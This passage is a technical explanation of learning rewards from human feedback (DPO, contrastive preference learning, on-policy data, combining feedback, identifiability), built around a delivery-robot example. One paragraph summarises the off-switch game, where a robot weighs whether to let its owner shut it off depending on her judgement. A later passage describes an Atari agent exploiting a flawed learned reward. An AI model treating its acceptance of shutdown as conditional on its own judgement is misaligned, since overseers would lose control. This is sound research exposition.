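where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum because the objective equals $-\tau\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \tau\log Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are the same. Solving for the reward gives

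$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\tau\log Z(x)$ cancels. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the log loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

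where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the policy is unknown in this formula, so ordinary supervised learning can minimise it.

Suppose the delivery robot's reference policy takes each route a third of the time, and people choose B over A in 88 of 100 comparisons. With $\tau = 1$, the loss is smallest when the robot takes B about 7.3 times as often as A. With $\tau = 10$, the ratio is only 1.22, because the stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference.

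In practice, DPO takes far fewer resources than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used for this purpose. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), training with PPO requires running four models together: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that estimates values. DPO needs only the first two, and the policy doesn't have to generate any answers during training.

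DPO still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a single underlying reward. Its loss also doesn't limit how often the robot takes options that nobody has compared. If the data contain only A and B, a robot that takes B 44% of the time, A 6% and C 50% has the same loss as one that takes B 88% of the time, A 12% and C never. With a separate reward model, the robot would practise, and whenever it took C, the reward model would score that choice, possibly wrongly, and the KL penalty would apply.

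### Contrastive preference learning

DPO's cancellation works because both answers have the same prompt. But two clips of a robot usually start in different states, and each contains many actions. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) handles such clips by starting from the regret model.

They assume that the ideal agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, with weight $\alpha$. As in maximum-causal-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the best policy and its advantage function then determine each other:

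$$\mathrm{Adv}^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a \mid s)$$

Substituting this into the regret model gives the probability that a person prefers segment $\sigma^+$ to segment $\sigma^-$:

$$P(\sigma^+ \succ \sigma^-) = \sigma\left(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right)$$

where the outer $\sigma$ is again the function in DPO's loss. The algorithm adjusts the policy to minimise the log loss of these predictions. It is supervised learning from start to finish, with no reward model and no estimates of value.

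Suppose the policy of the robot next to the rug gives each of the two forward steps a probability of 0.5 and each of the two backward steps 0.2. With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, the predicted probability that the owner prefers the forward clip is $0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) \approx 0.86$. If she prefers it, training makes the forward steps more likely and the backward steps less likely. The troublesome constant disappears, because adding it to every log-probability would stop the probabilities from adding up to one.

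If the segments are single answers to the same prompt and a KL penalty replaces the bonus for randomness, the formula becomes DPO's.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images. They trained the policies first by supervised learning and then on preferences. The method matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it did better than those methods on five of six tasks. Later work, such as *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), has extended the approach to robots that must also respect safety limits.

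The paper proves that the method finds the optimal policy if people's preferences follow the regret model and the number of comparisons is unlimited. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has compared, so the paper also offers versions of the method that keep the policy closer to the data.

The guarantee also depends on the regret model being right. Suppose the owner compares only the total penalty within each clip. She is then indifferent between the forward and backward clips, and the algorithm will learn to make both equally likely. A reward model fitted to her answers could still learn that every step carries the same penalty, and the robot could then plan a short route, provided the end of the task is handled correctly. Knox and colleagues see this as an argument for the usual two-stage method, which can work whether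 people compare rewards or regret.

### Fresh answers and data coverage

Direct methods can learn from a static set of comparisons, but the answers in it may differ from those the policy gives later. *On-policy* data instead consists of comparisons between answers that the current policy has just generated. In on-policy DPO, the policy generates new pairs of answers in each round, a person or another model labels them, and the usual DPO update follows.

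In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) use *coverage* to explain why this can help. Coverage is how well the policy that generates the answers represents the differences that matter to the target policy. Suppose the delivery robot at first takes route B on 1% of its trips. If the owner compares random pairs of trips, only about 2% of the comparisons will be between B and another route. Once an update has raised B's share to 50%, half of the comparisons will be, so each round produces better data for the next.

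Kim and colleagues put this into numbers for an idealised problem. Let $C$ be a coverage coefficient that grows as coverage gets worse, $R$ a limit on the size of the policy's parameters, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error in those parameters. Leaving out constants and less important factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

$$n_{\text{static}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\ C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

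With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formulas give 10 million static comparisons and 490,000 on-policy ones. The first formula is a worst-case limit for any method that uses only answers from the starting policy. The second holds only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the class of policies is simple and includes the target, and the batches are large enough to overcome the poor initial coverage.

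The advantage comes from coverage rather than from fresh data as such. Kim and colleagues also show that two rounds are enough if half of each batch comes from the policy and the other half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the relevant differences.

They tested DPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 using AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges answers against those of a reference model, with a correction for length. The starting model won 32.0% of the comparisons. Three passes over static data raised this to 41.3%, while three rounds of on-policy training raised it to 45.4%. In a summarisation task, training on static data stopped helping early and then made the model worse, but on-policy training kept improving it.

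Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found that the best choice of data depends on the model. They trained three language models with DPO for one or two rounds, using either the model's own answers (on-policy data) or answers from an existing dataset. The table shows the length-corrected win rates on the same benchmark.

| Training data | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
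|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Static | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Static, then static | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Static, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

Llama 3 benefited more from its own answers throughout. Zephyr did better with static data at first and with its own answers afterwards. Phi-2 got worse when it trained on its own answers, whether from the start or after static data. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse answers to learn what people prefer, and later high-quality answers to refine its behaviour.

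This fits the theory of Kim and colleagues. A weak model rarely produces a good answer, so comparing its own answers gives poor coverage, and an ordinary batch may be too small to start the improvement. A varied static dataset can contain the good answers that the model lacks. But Sun and colleagues didn't measure the coefficient $C$, so this explanation is only plausible.

In one study a reward model labelled the new pairs, and in the other a preference model called PairRM labelled all pairs, so neither study used human labels for these comparisons. Language models also judged the results. The experiments therefore show how efficiently a policy can learn a fixed model's preferences. They also make direct and two-stage methods harder to distinguish, because on-policy DPO with such labels replaces the reinforcement learning algorithm but still relies on a learned reward or preference model.

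### When a separate reward model helps

If data is unlimited, the policy is sufficiently flexible and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, DPO and the two-stage method have the same optimal policy. Any difference between them must come from limited data, imperfect models or the training algorithm.

A reward model is useful when the reward is simpler than the behaviour it leads to, as in Abbeel and Ng's grid. Liu and colleagues conclude from recent theory that explicit reward models can have an advantage when comparisons are scarce or the assumptions are somewhat wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can represent people's preferences well enough. A reward model can also score new answers without asking anyone, which DPO on a fixed dataset can't do. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites earlier findings that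 a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model hurts DPO more than PPO.

People's choices may not fit any single reward. Suppose they usually prefer route A to B, B to C and C to A. No assignment of returns can reproduce this cycle, so both approaches would be wrong to assume that a reward explains the choices. A 2024 framework by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead scores a policy by how often people prefer its answers to those of a reference policy. If preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry formula, one choice of scoring function gives the same optimal policy as DPO and PPO.

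New comparisons can fix poor coverage but not a judge's bias. Kim and colleagues point out that if the labels are inaccurate, on-policy DPO converges to the preferences of whoever or whatever supplies the labels.

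## Combining several kinds of human input

The owner of the delivery robot will probably give it more than one kind of input. She may steer it along route B on its first day, compare two clips a week later, and switch it off when it next heads for the rug. All three give the robot information about $w$, her dislike of wheel marks. To combine them, the robot needs a single way to interpret a trajectory, a key press and a loss of power as evidence about the same reward.

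### Every input as a choice

Jeon and colleagues treat each input as a *reward-rational choice*. To interpret one, the robot needs the set of options the person chose from and a *grounding function*, which maps each option to the trajectory it stands for. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the choice from the returns of these trajectories. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average return.

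| Input | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on the screen | That trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Push | Every push the person could have given | The robot's plan, bent smoothly in the direction of the push |
| Switching off | "Off" or doing nothing | Standing still from now on, or the rest of the robot's plan |
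| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that leads to that state |

The options in a comparison are known because the software displayed them, but the options a demonstration was chosen from have to be guessed. However, a demonstration shows that the owner chose one trajectory over a great many alternatives, not just one or two. Most of those alternatives never reach the destination, so the demonstration can show how much she cares about delivery, which a comparison between two clips that both end there can't.

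A hand-written reward also fits the scheme. The programmer chose it from the rewards she could have written, presumably because it worked in the situations she had in mind. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights and a hand-written reward that worked in two training scenes. Many of the candidates consistent with this reward still moved the arm badly in two new scenes. Adding one improved trajectory and one comparison left only candidates that produced the right motion in all four scenes.

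### What switching off reveals

Suppose a delivery is worth 6 to the owner, and the robot is about to take route A. Letting it continue has a return of $6 - 3 - w = 3 - w$, and switching it off has a return of 0 because standing still has no penalty. With $\beta = 1$, she switches it off with probability 0.12 if $w = 1$ and 0.98 if $w = 7$. If she switches it off, the robot should conclude that she probably minds the rug a lot, and avoid it next time as well. However, the robot can't tell from this what she would have preferred instead.

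*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) asks whether a robot has any reason to let a person switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates that its plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6 to its owner. Acting at once is worth −1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot announces the plan and waits, an owner who judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth $0.5 \times 4 = 2$. This benefit depends on the robot's uncertainty, since a robot that is sure of its plan's value gains nothing by waiting. It also depends on the owner's judgement. If she decides correctly only half the time, waiting is worth −0.5 and the robot does better to switch itself off.

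### What a clean rug reveals

People leave evidence about their preferences without meaning to. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a robot usually arrives in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves. If a carpet on the shortest path through a room is still pristine, the people who live there have probably walked around it on purpose.

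Suppose the owner has crossed the room three times since she last cleaned the rug, choosing among the three routes with $\beta = 1$, and any crossing of the rug leaves a mark. If $w = 0$, she avoids the rug on a single trip with probability 0.13, so it stays clean with probability $0.13^3 \approx 0.002$. If $w = 4$, the probability is $0.89^3 \approx 0.71$. A clean rug is about 300 times as likely if she minds wheel marks as if she doesn't. But the robot has to know how often she has crossed the room, because if she has been on holiday since the cleaning, the rug would be clean whether or not she minds marks.

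Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. Jeon and colleagues had to change this calculation because their framework averages the returns of these pasts before applying the Boltzmann formula. They also adapted the off switch from a single decision to a whole trajectory, so their framework partly reinterprets earlier methods.

### Multiplying the evidence

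Once every input has a probability under each candidate reward, combining them is simple. If the inputs are independent given the reward, the robot multiplies their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options from which the person chose $c_i$. Each kind of input can have its own $\beta_i$, since a person may be more reliable at comparing clips than at steering.

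Suppose the robot considers $w = 1$, 3, 5 and 7 equally likely. The owner demonstrates route B once, and then prefers A to C in a comparison. With $\beta = 1$ for both, the probabilities are:

| $w$ | She demonstrates B | She prefers A to C | Product | Probability of $w$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
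| 7 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The demonstration makes low values of $w$ less likely and the comparison makes high values less likely, so 3 becomes the most likely value. Adding the comparison changes which route the robot takes when a trolley blocks route B. After the demonstration alone, the average $w$ is about 4.8, so the robot takes route C. After both inputs, the average is about 3.1, so it takes route A.

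As with policy shaping, the independence assumption fails if the owner consistently misjudges a route, because the same error affects both her steering and her answer.

The robot can use the same probabilities to choose which kind of input to ask for next. Jeon and colleagues tested this on 25-by-25 grids where the reward depended on each square's colour. At every step, their algorithm chose the demonstration or comparison that was expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, because they could target the remaining doubts. Using both led to a smaller loss than demonstrations alone and took fewer questions than comparisons alone. However, the simulated people never made mistakes, and the algorithm ignored how much longer a demonstration takes than a comparison.

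When a person can give several kinds of input, the kind they choose is also informative. Jeon and colleagues call this choice a *meta-choice*. If the owner could have pushed the robot onto route B but switched it off instead, she may not want a delivery by any route right now. A robot that assumes she could only switch it off or do nothing would miss this.

### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

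Most practical systems use different inputs at different stages instead of multiplying probabilities, and demonstrations typically come first. Demonstrations get the agent to states worth judging, and later comparisons can help it outperform the demonstrator.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* combined the two for nine games. Its agent builds on *deep Q-learning from demonstrations*, which Hester and colleagues introduced in 2018 for tasks with a known reward. That algorithm keeps the demonstrated steps permanently in the replay buffer, while the agent's own oldest steps make way for new ones. Since demonstrations show only one action in most states, the data say nothing about the other actions, and the agent may overrate them. The algorithm therefore adds a loss for each demonstrated action $a_E$:

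$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $\ell$ is a fixed margin for every other action and 0 for $a_E$ itself. Suppose the robot values its first step at $-4.6$ along route A and $-5$ along route B, which the owner demonstrated. With a margin of 0.8, the loss is $(-4.6 + 0.8) + 5 = 1.2$, and it reaches zero only when B leads by at least 0.8.

In the Atari work, a reward model supplied the reward. The training proceeded as follows:

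1. A professional game tester played each game, and the agent trained on these demonstrations.
2. The agent played, and an annotator compared pairs of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. A reward model learned from the answers.
3. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, this time with predicted rewards.
4. The agent practised while the annotator kept comparing new clips, up to 6,800 pairs in all.

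The annotator was usually a program that preferred the clip with the higher game score. With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. The demonstrations were essential in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. Even a fifth of them, usually a single playthrough, made a clear difference.

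Adding a second input sometimes hurt performance. In Enduro, the demonstrator played rather badly, and agents did better without the demonstrations. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made the agent considerably worse than imitation alone. The researchers reduced this harm by generating extra comparisons in which a demonstrated clip was always preferred to a clip from the agent's early play. The extra comparisons also helped in Montezuma's Revenge and Hero, but they hurt performance in Breakout because the demonstrator had not used the game's best strategy, tunneling behind the wall of bricks.

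### Ranking imperfect demonstrations

People can rank demonstrations even when all of them are mediocre. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used such rankings in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Their algorithm, T-REX, trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of demonstrations, so that the higher-ranked demonstration in each pair gets the higher total predicted reward. An agent then maximises the learned reward.

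Suppose the owner has $w = 5$ and has never thought of route B. She has recorded route C, route A and a rambling nine-step trip around the rug, with returns of $-7$, $-8$ and $-9$, and she ranks them in that order from best to worst. The ranking fits only rewards that penalise every step and add an extra penalty for each rug step of four to six times the ordinary one. Route B is best under all of these rewards, so the robot learns to take it and does better than any trip it has seen. A behaviour clone would have copied one of the three recordings.

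On several Atari games and simulated robot tasks, T-REX agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. The method needs demonstrations that differ in the ways that matter for the task. Without the recording of route A, the ranking would show only that shorter trips are better, and the robot would cross the rug.

### From InstructGPT to automatic checks

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT language models in the same order as the Atari agents, first on demonstrations and then on preferences. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate these answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, a reward model learned from the rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the language model to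 maximise the predicted reward. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Human demonstrations and preferences have since become a smaller part of some training pipelines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such pipeline, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. The laboratory first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar problems, using rewards from automatic checks of the answer and its format. R1-Zero became good at these problems without demonstrations of how to reason, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

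For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to starting with demonstrations. It used several thousand worked solutions, most of them written by models and then cleaned up by human annotators. After another round of training with automatic checks, the model learned from a much larger set of examples, many of which it had generated itself. The last stage combined automatic checks with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, because programs can't check qualities such as tact. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the judgements used to train the helpfulness reward model. This is *AI feedback*, in which a model replaces the human annotator. People still influence such a system by editing its examples and writing the guidelines for its judges, but they compare far fewer answers themselves.

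### Averaging separate reward models

Direct comparisons of input types are rare, because few researchers can collect several kinds from the same people on the same task. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mainly walking robots and driving. The six kinds were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (which assign a value to a group of similar states and actions), and comparisons between such groups. They trained each reward model on 10,000 pieces of feedback.

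Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations worked best for a simulated swimmer. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, although they performed relatively well when feedback was scarce. A reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted the agent's success. For example, agents controlling a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true one.

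Metz and colleagues combined the inputs by putting the six models' predictions on a common scale and averaging them. The average matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d, another simulated robot, it was no better than a typical single type and sometimes worse. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, every pair of types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Corrections were the weakest type there, so adding more types does not always help.

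Averaging can go wrong even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose one model learns from comparisons of A and C that $w = 4$, and another learns only from comparisons of B and C, which don't involve the rug. The second model still has to output a value, say its starting value of 0. The average is then 2, which leaves the robot indifferent between A and B. If the robot multiplies probabilities instead, the estimate stays at 4, because the second set of answers is equally likely under every $w$.

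### One reward for all the evidence

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, applied this multiplication to neural networks. Their method learns from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops. A single network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action, and these define a distribution $q$ over rewards. Training maximises

$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\left[\log p_m(\mathcal{D}_m \mid R)\right] - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

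where $\mathcal{D}_m$ is the feedback of type $m$, $p_m$ is the model of how people give it, and $p$ is the prior. Since adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, the programmer doesn't have to decide how much a rating should count against a demonstration. That depends on the assumed reliability of each. A further term keeps the rewards consistent with a second network that estimates action values, which the models of demonstrations and stops require.

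The model of stops also uses their timing. A person becomes more likely to stop the agent as its mistakes accumulate. If $\Delta_t$ is the regret of the action at step $t$, the probability of a stop at step $\tau$ is

$$h_\tau = 1 - \exp\left(-\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau - t}\, \Delta_t\right)$$

where $\kappa$ measures the person's impatience and $\rho$ how well she remembers earlier mistakes. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a single step that is 2 worse than the best leads to a stop with probability 0.63.

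Baur and colleagues tested each type alone, every pair and the full set on three grids and three control tasks. Nearly everything worked on two of the control tasks, so the table shows only the other four environments. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward gets about 100. In the first two columns of scores, each type contributes a fixed amount of feedback, so the full set has far more data than any single type. In the last three columns, the total number of pieces of feedback is the same whichever types are used.

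| Task | Best single type | All four | Best single type, equal total | Best pair, equal total | All four, equal total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84 | 100 | 62 | 99 | 62 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 95 | 100 | 70 | 88 | 53 |
| Grid with a trap | 78 | 95 | 75 | 76 | 46 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 116 | 94 | 116 | 101 | 112 |

On the grids, more kinds of feedback helped when they were added to what the agent already had. When the total amount of feedback was held equal, using all four types lost its advantage, and on two grids it did clearly worse than the best single type. Demonstrations with ratings were the best pair on the cliff and sparse grids. For the spacecraft, demonstrations alone were best throughout. The grid scores are uncertain by up to 12 points, and picking the best of six pairs after seeing the results makes pairs look better than they are. A search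 chose how to split the total among the types. It could have given the full set nearly the same split as the best pair, so some of the gap between them probably comes from an imperfect search. The equal total also counts a demonstration and a rating as one piece each, although they can take very different amounts of a person's time.

The evidence that joint inference outperforms averaging is stronger. Joint inference on all four types scored 100 on the cliff grid and 95 on the trap grid, compared with 55 and 47 for averaging separately trained reward models. It also took about 5 seconds on a grid, while a sampling method for the same kind of problem took about 155.

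Combining several inputs can also protect the agent when one of them is bad. When Baur and colleagues corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops without telling the algorithm, the agent using the full set kept at least 90% of its score on every grid. Corrupted demonstrations did more damage, lowering the score to between 38% and 77% of the original. The demonstrator in that test acted almost at random, but the algorithm assumed near-perfect play and so weighted the demonstrations heavily.

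### How far to trust simulated people

In the MAVRL experiments, a simulated person compared clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula and stopped the agent according to the formula above. The algorithm used the same formulas to interpret the feedback. Even in the corruption tests, most changes affected only how noisy or impatient the simulated person was. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can combine feedback from people who behave as it assumes, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work with real people.

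Metz and colleagues simulated human error by adding random noise to the values behind the feedback, but people also make systematic mistakes, which this noise doesn't represent. The simulation also favours some types of feedback, because ratings and comparisons came directly from the true reward, whereas demonstrations and corrections came from trained policies that were not optimal. Descriptions did well, but Metz and colleagues concede that collecting them from people would be difficult. Their ranking of the six types is therefore a weak guide to what a programmer should ask real people for.

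The Atari study is more informative because it tested both human annotators and the program, with demonstrations in both cases. Human answers and the program's answers led to similar scores in most games. Human answers were better only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised the character's death, which the game score does not. Annotators also tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, because they wanted to encourage it. The reward model instead learned to reward the movement itself, and the agent got stuck repeating it. The program's answers did not cause this problem because they were based only on the score.

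## What human input leaves undetermined about the reward

More answers would not have helped the Atari agent whose annotators favoured exploration, because its reward model was fitted under a wrong assumption about what their answers meant. This is *misspecification*, a wrong model of the person. In *ambiguity*, the model of the person is right but several rewards fit the data equally well. For example, the delivery robot learns nothing about $w$ from its owner's answers about routes B and C, however many questions the owner answers.

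### What unlimited data would reveal

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains under several kinds of input. They assume unlimited data and a correct model of the person, including the reliability $\beta$. The table leaves out steps that can never happen, since no data could reveal their reward.

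| Input | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations without mistakes | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal where the person goes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between possible outcomes of an action if the average stays the same |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of clips of any length | None |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential-based shaping with equal potentials for all starting states |
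| Comparisons of clips without mistakes | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and in some tasks other changes |
| Comparisons of whole trajectories without mistakes | At least this scaling and the same shaping |

A flawless demonstrator shows which actions are best but not by how much. A reward $R'$ fits her policy whenever there is a function $\psi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R'(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s)$$

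for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal. Here $\psi$ plays the part of the value function. It can be any function at all, and the reward can penalise inferior actions by any amount. If the owner always takes route B, then $w = 5$ and $w = 50$ fit equally well. In states she never visits, the reward is almost unrestricted, as long as it gives her no reason to go there.

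Occasional mistakes supply the missing information about $w$. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = 5$, an owner who chooses between A and B takes A about once in 21 trips, but with $w = 50$ she almost never does. Her choices still can't show which outcome of an action she dislikes. Suppose that crossing the rug leaves a mark half the time. She may lose 4 for every crossing, or 8 for a crossing that leaves a mark and nothing for a clean one, or 8 for a clean crossing and nothing for one that leaves a mark. The average loss is 4 in each case, so she behaves the same way. Comparing clips can distinguish these cases, because a clip shows whether a mark appeared.

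The table's most favourable result, for comparisons of clips of any length, requires people to also answer unusual questions that compare a single step with an empty clip, in effect asking whether the step is better than nothing. Comparisons of clips of equal length leave a constant undetermined, as with advantages fitted to preferences. The result also requires people to make mistakes at exactly the rates the Boltzmann formula predicts, because the size of a reward difference shows only in how often they choose the worse clip. If people never make mistakes, their answers reveal only a ranking. For example, an owner who never errs ranks the three routes B, A, C for any $w$ between 2 and 4, so the robot learns less about $w$ from her than from an owner who sometimes errs.

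### When ambiguity does harm

If the robot only needs the best policy for the environment it learned in, most of this ambiguity is harmless. Route B is best whether $w$ is 5 or 50. Skalse and colleagues name one exception, which is comparisons made without mistakes in an environment where chance plays a part. Suppose someone locks the door to route B on half of all days, and on those days a robot that heads for B has to take C instead. Heading for B is worth $-6$ on average and route A is worth $-(3+w)$, so A is better if $w$ is below 3. The ranking B, A, C holds for values of $w$ both above and below 3, so the robot can't use it to decide between A and heading for B.

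Reusing the reward in a changed environment is riskier. Suppose the owner actually loses 8 for each mark, and then fits the robot with new wheels that leave none. Route A is now best, with a return of $-3$. A robot that has learned a penalty of 4 per crossing expects $-7$ from A and keeps taking B. One that has learned a penalty of 8 per clean crossing expects $-11$ from A. All these rewards were equivalent with the old wheels. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen with any input that doesn't determine how reward is distributed across an action's possible outcomes. Wherever an action's outcomes have changed, the learned reward for that action can have any average value.

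The theorem requires rewards that depend on the next state. A programmer can rule out this particular ambiguity by making the reward depend only on the current state and action, but such a reward may encode an advantage and lead a robot to choose the wrong actions after its steering changes.

More varied data can help, such as watching which route the owner takes when a trolley blocks B. Skalse and colleagues show that two inputs together always leave less ambiguity than either alone if each rules out something the other doesn't. But most kinds of input leave similar ambiguity in a fixed environment, so they consider it more promising to collect data from several environments.

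### A strong dislike or a careless choice

So far we have assumed a known value for the owner's reliability, $\beta$. If $\beta$ is unknown, the same answers can fit different values of $w$. For example, if the owner chooses B over A 88% of the time, $w$ is about 4 when $\beta = 1$, but any other values of $\beta$ and $w$ with $\beta(w-2) = 2$ fit just as well.

| $\beta$ | $w$ | Chooses B over A | Chooses B over C | Better route if a trolley blocks B |
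|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 88% | 98% | A |
| 1 | 4 | 88% | 88% | A and C equal |
| 0.5 | 6 | 88% | 73% | C |

A careful owner with a mild dislike of wheel marks and a careless owner with a strong dislike give the same answers about A and B, however often the robot asks. Questions about B and C can tell them apart because the answers reveal $\beta$, but only if people are equally careful in both comparisons. They may well be more careful when counting steps than when imagining marks on a rug.

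*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that a learner with the wrong $\beta$ still learns a reward that ranks all policies correctly, if it is free to rescale the whole reward. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with penalties of 2 per step and 8 per rug step predicts the same choices as $\beta = 1$ with penalties of 1 and 4, and both rewards favour the same routes. The robot in the table can't rescale its reward this way because it has fixed the penalty per step at 1, so it can only compensate for a wrong $\beta$ by changing $w$.

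### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

People's mistakes are more varied than a single number $\beta$ can describe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it is impossible to learn both the reward and the pattern of mistakes from behaviour without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and bias. Observers see only the policy $p(R)$.

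For any policy and any reward, some planner connects the two. An owner who always takes route B could be any of the following:

- a competent planner who dislikes long trips and wheel marks, with $w = 4$;
- a perverse planner who likes long trips and wheel marks but always picks the route she likes least;
- a creature of habit who has no preferences and takes B whatever the reward is;
- a short-sighted planner whose only reward is for making exactly the moves that she makes.

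Watching her in more environments won't show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover everything she does. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if every reward remains possible, then for any policy the robot adopts, there is a reward under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. Their argument then has three steps:

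1. Every explanation has to reproduce the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. The habit and the reward for making exactly these moves need only a few lines of code on top of the policy, so they are among the simplest explanations.
2. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program. The perverse owner is therefore about as simple as the competent one.
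3. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably much more complex, because it must also specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large the mistake is.

The first two steps have proofs that assume a programming language that can express these operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with experiments on *anchoring*, in which irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, influence what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to give the strength of this effect for each person and product. They add that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and can change within one person, and that nobody has yet found a simple way to derive someone's goals from their behaviour.

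### Replies to the argument

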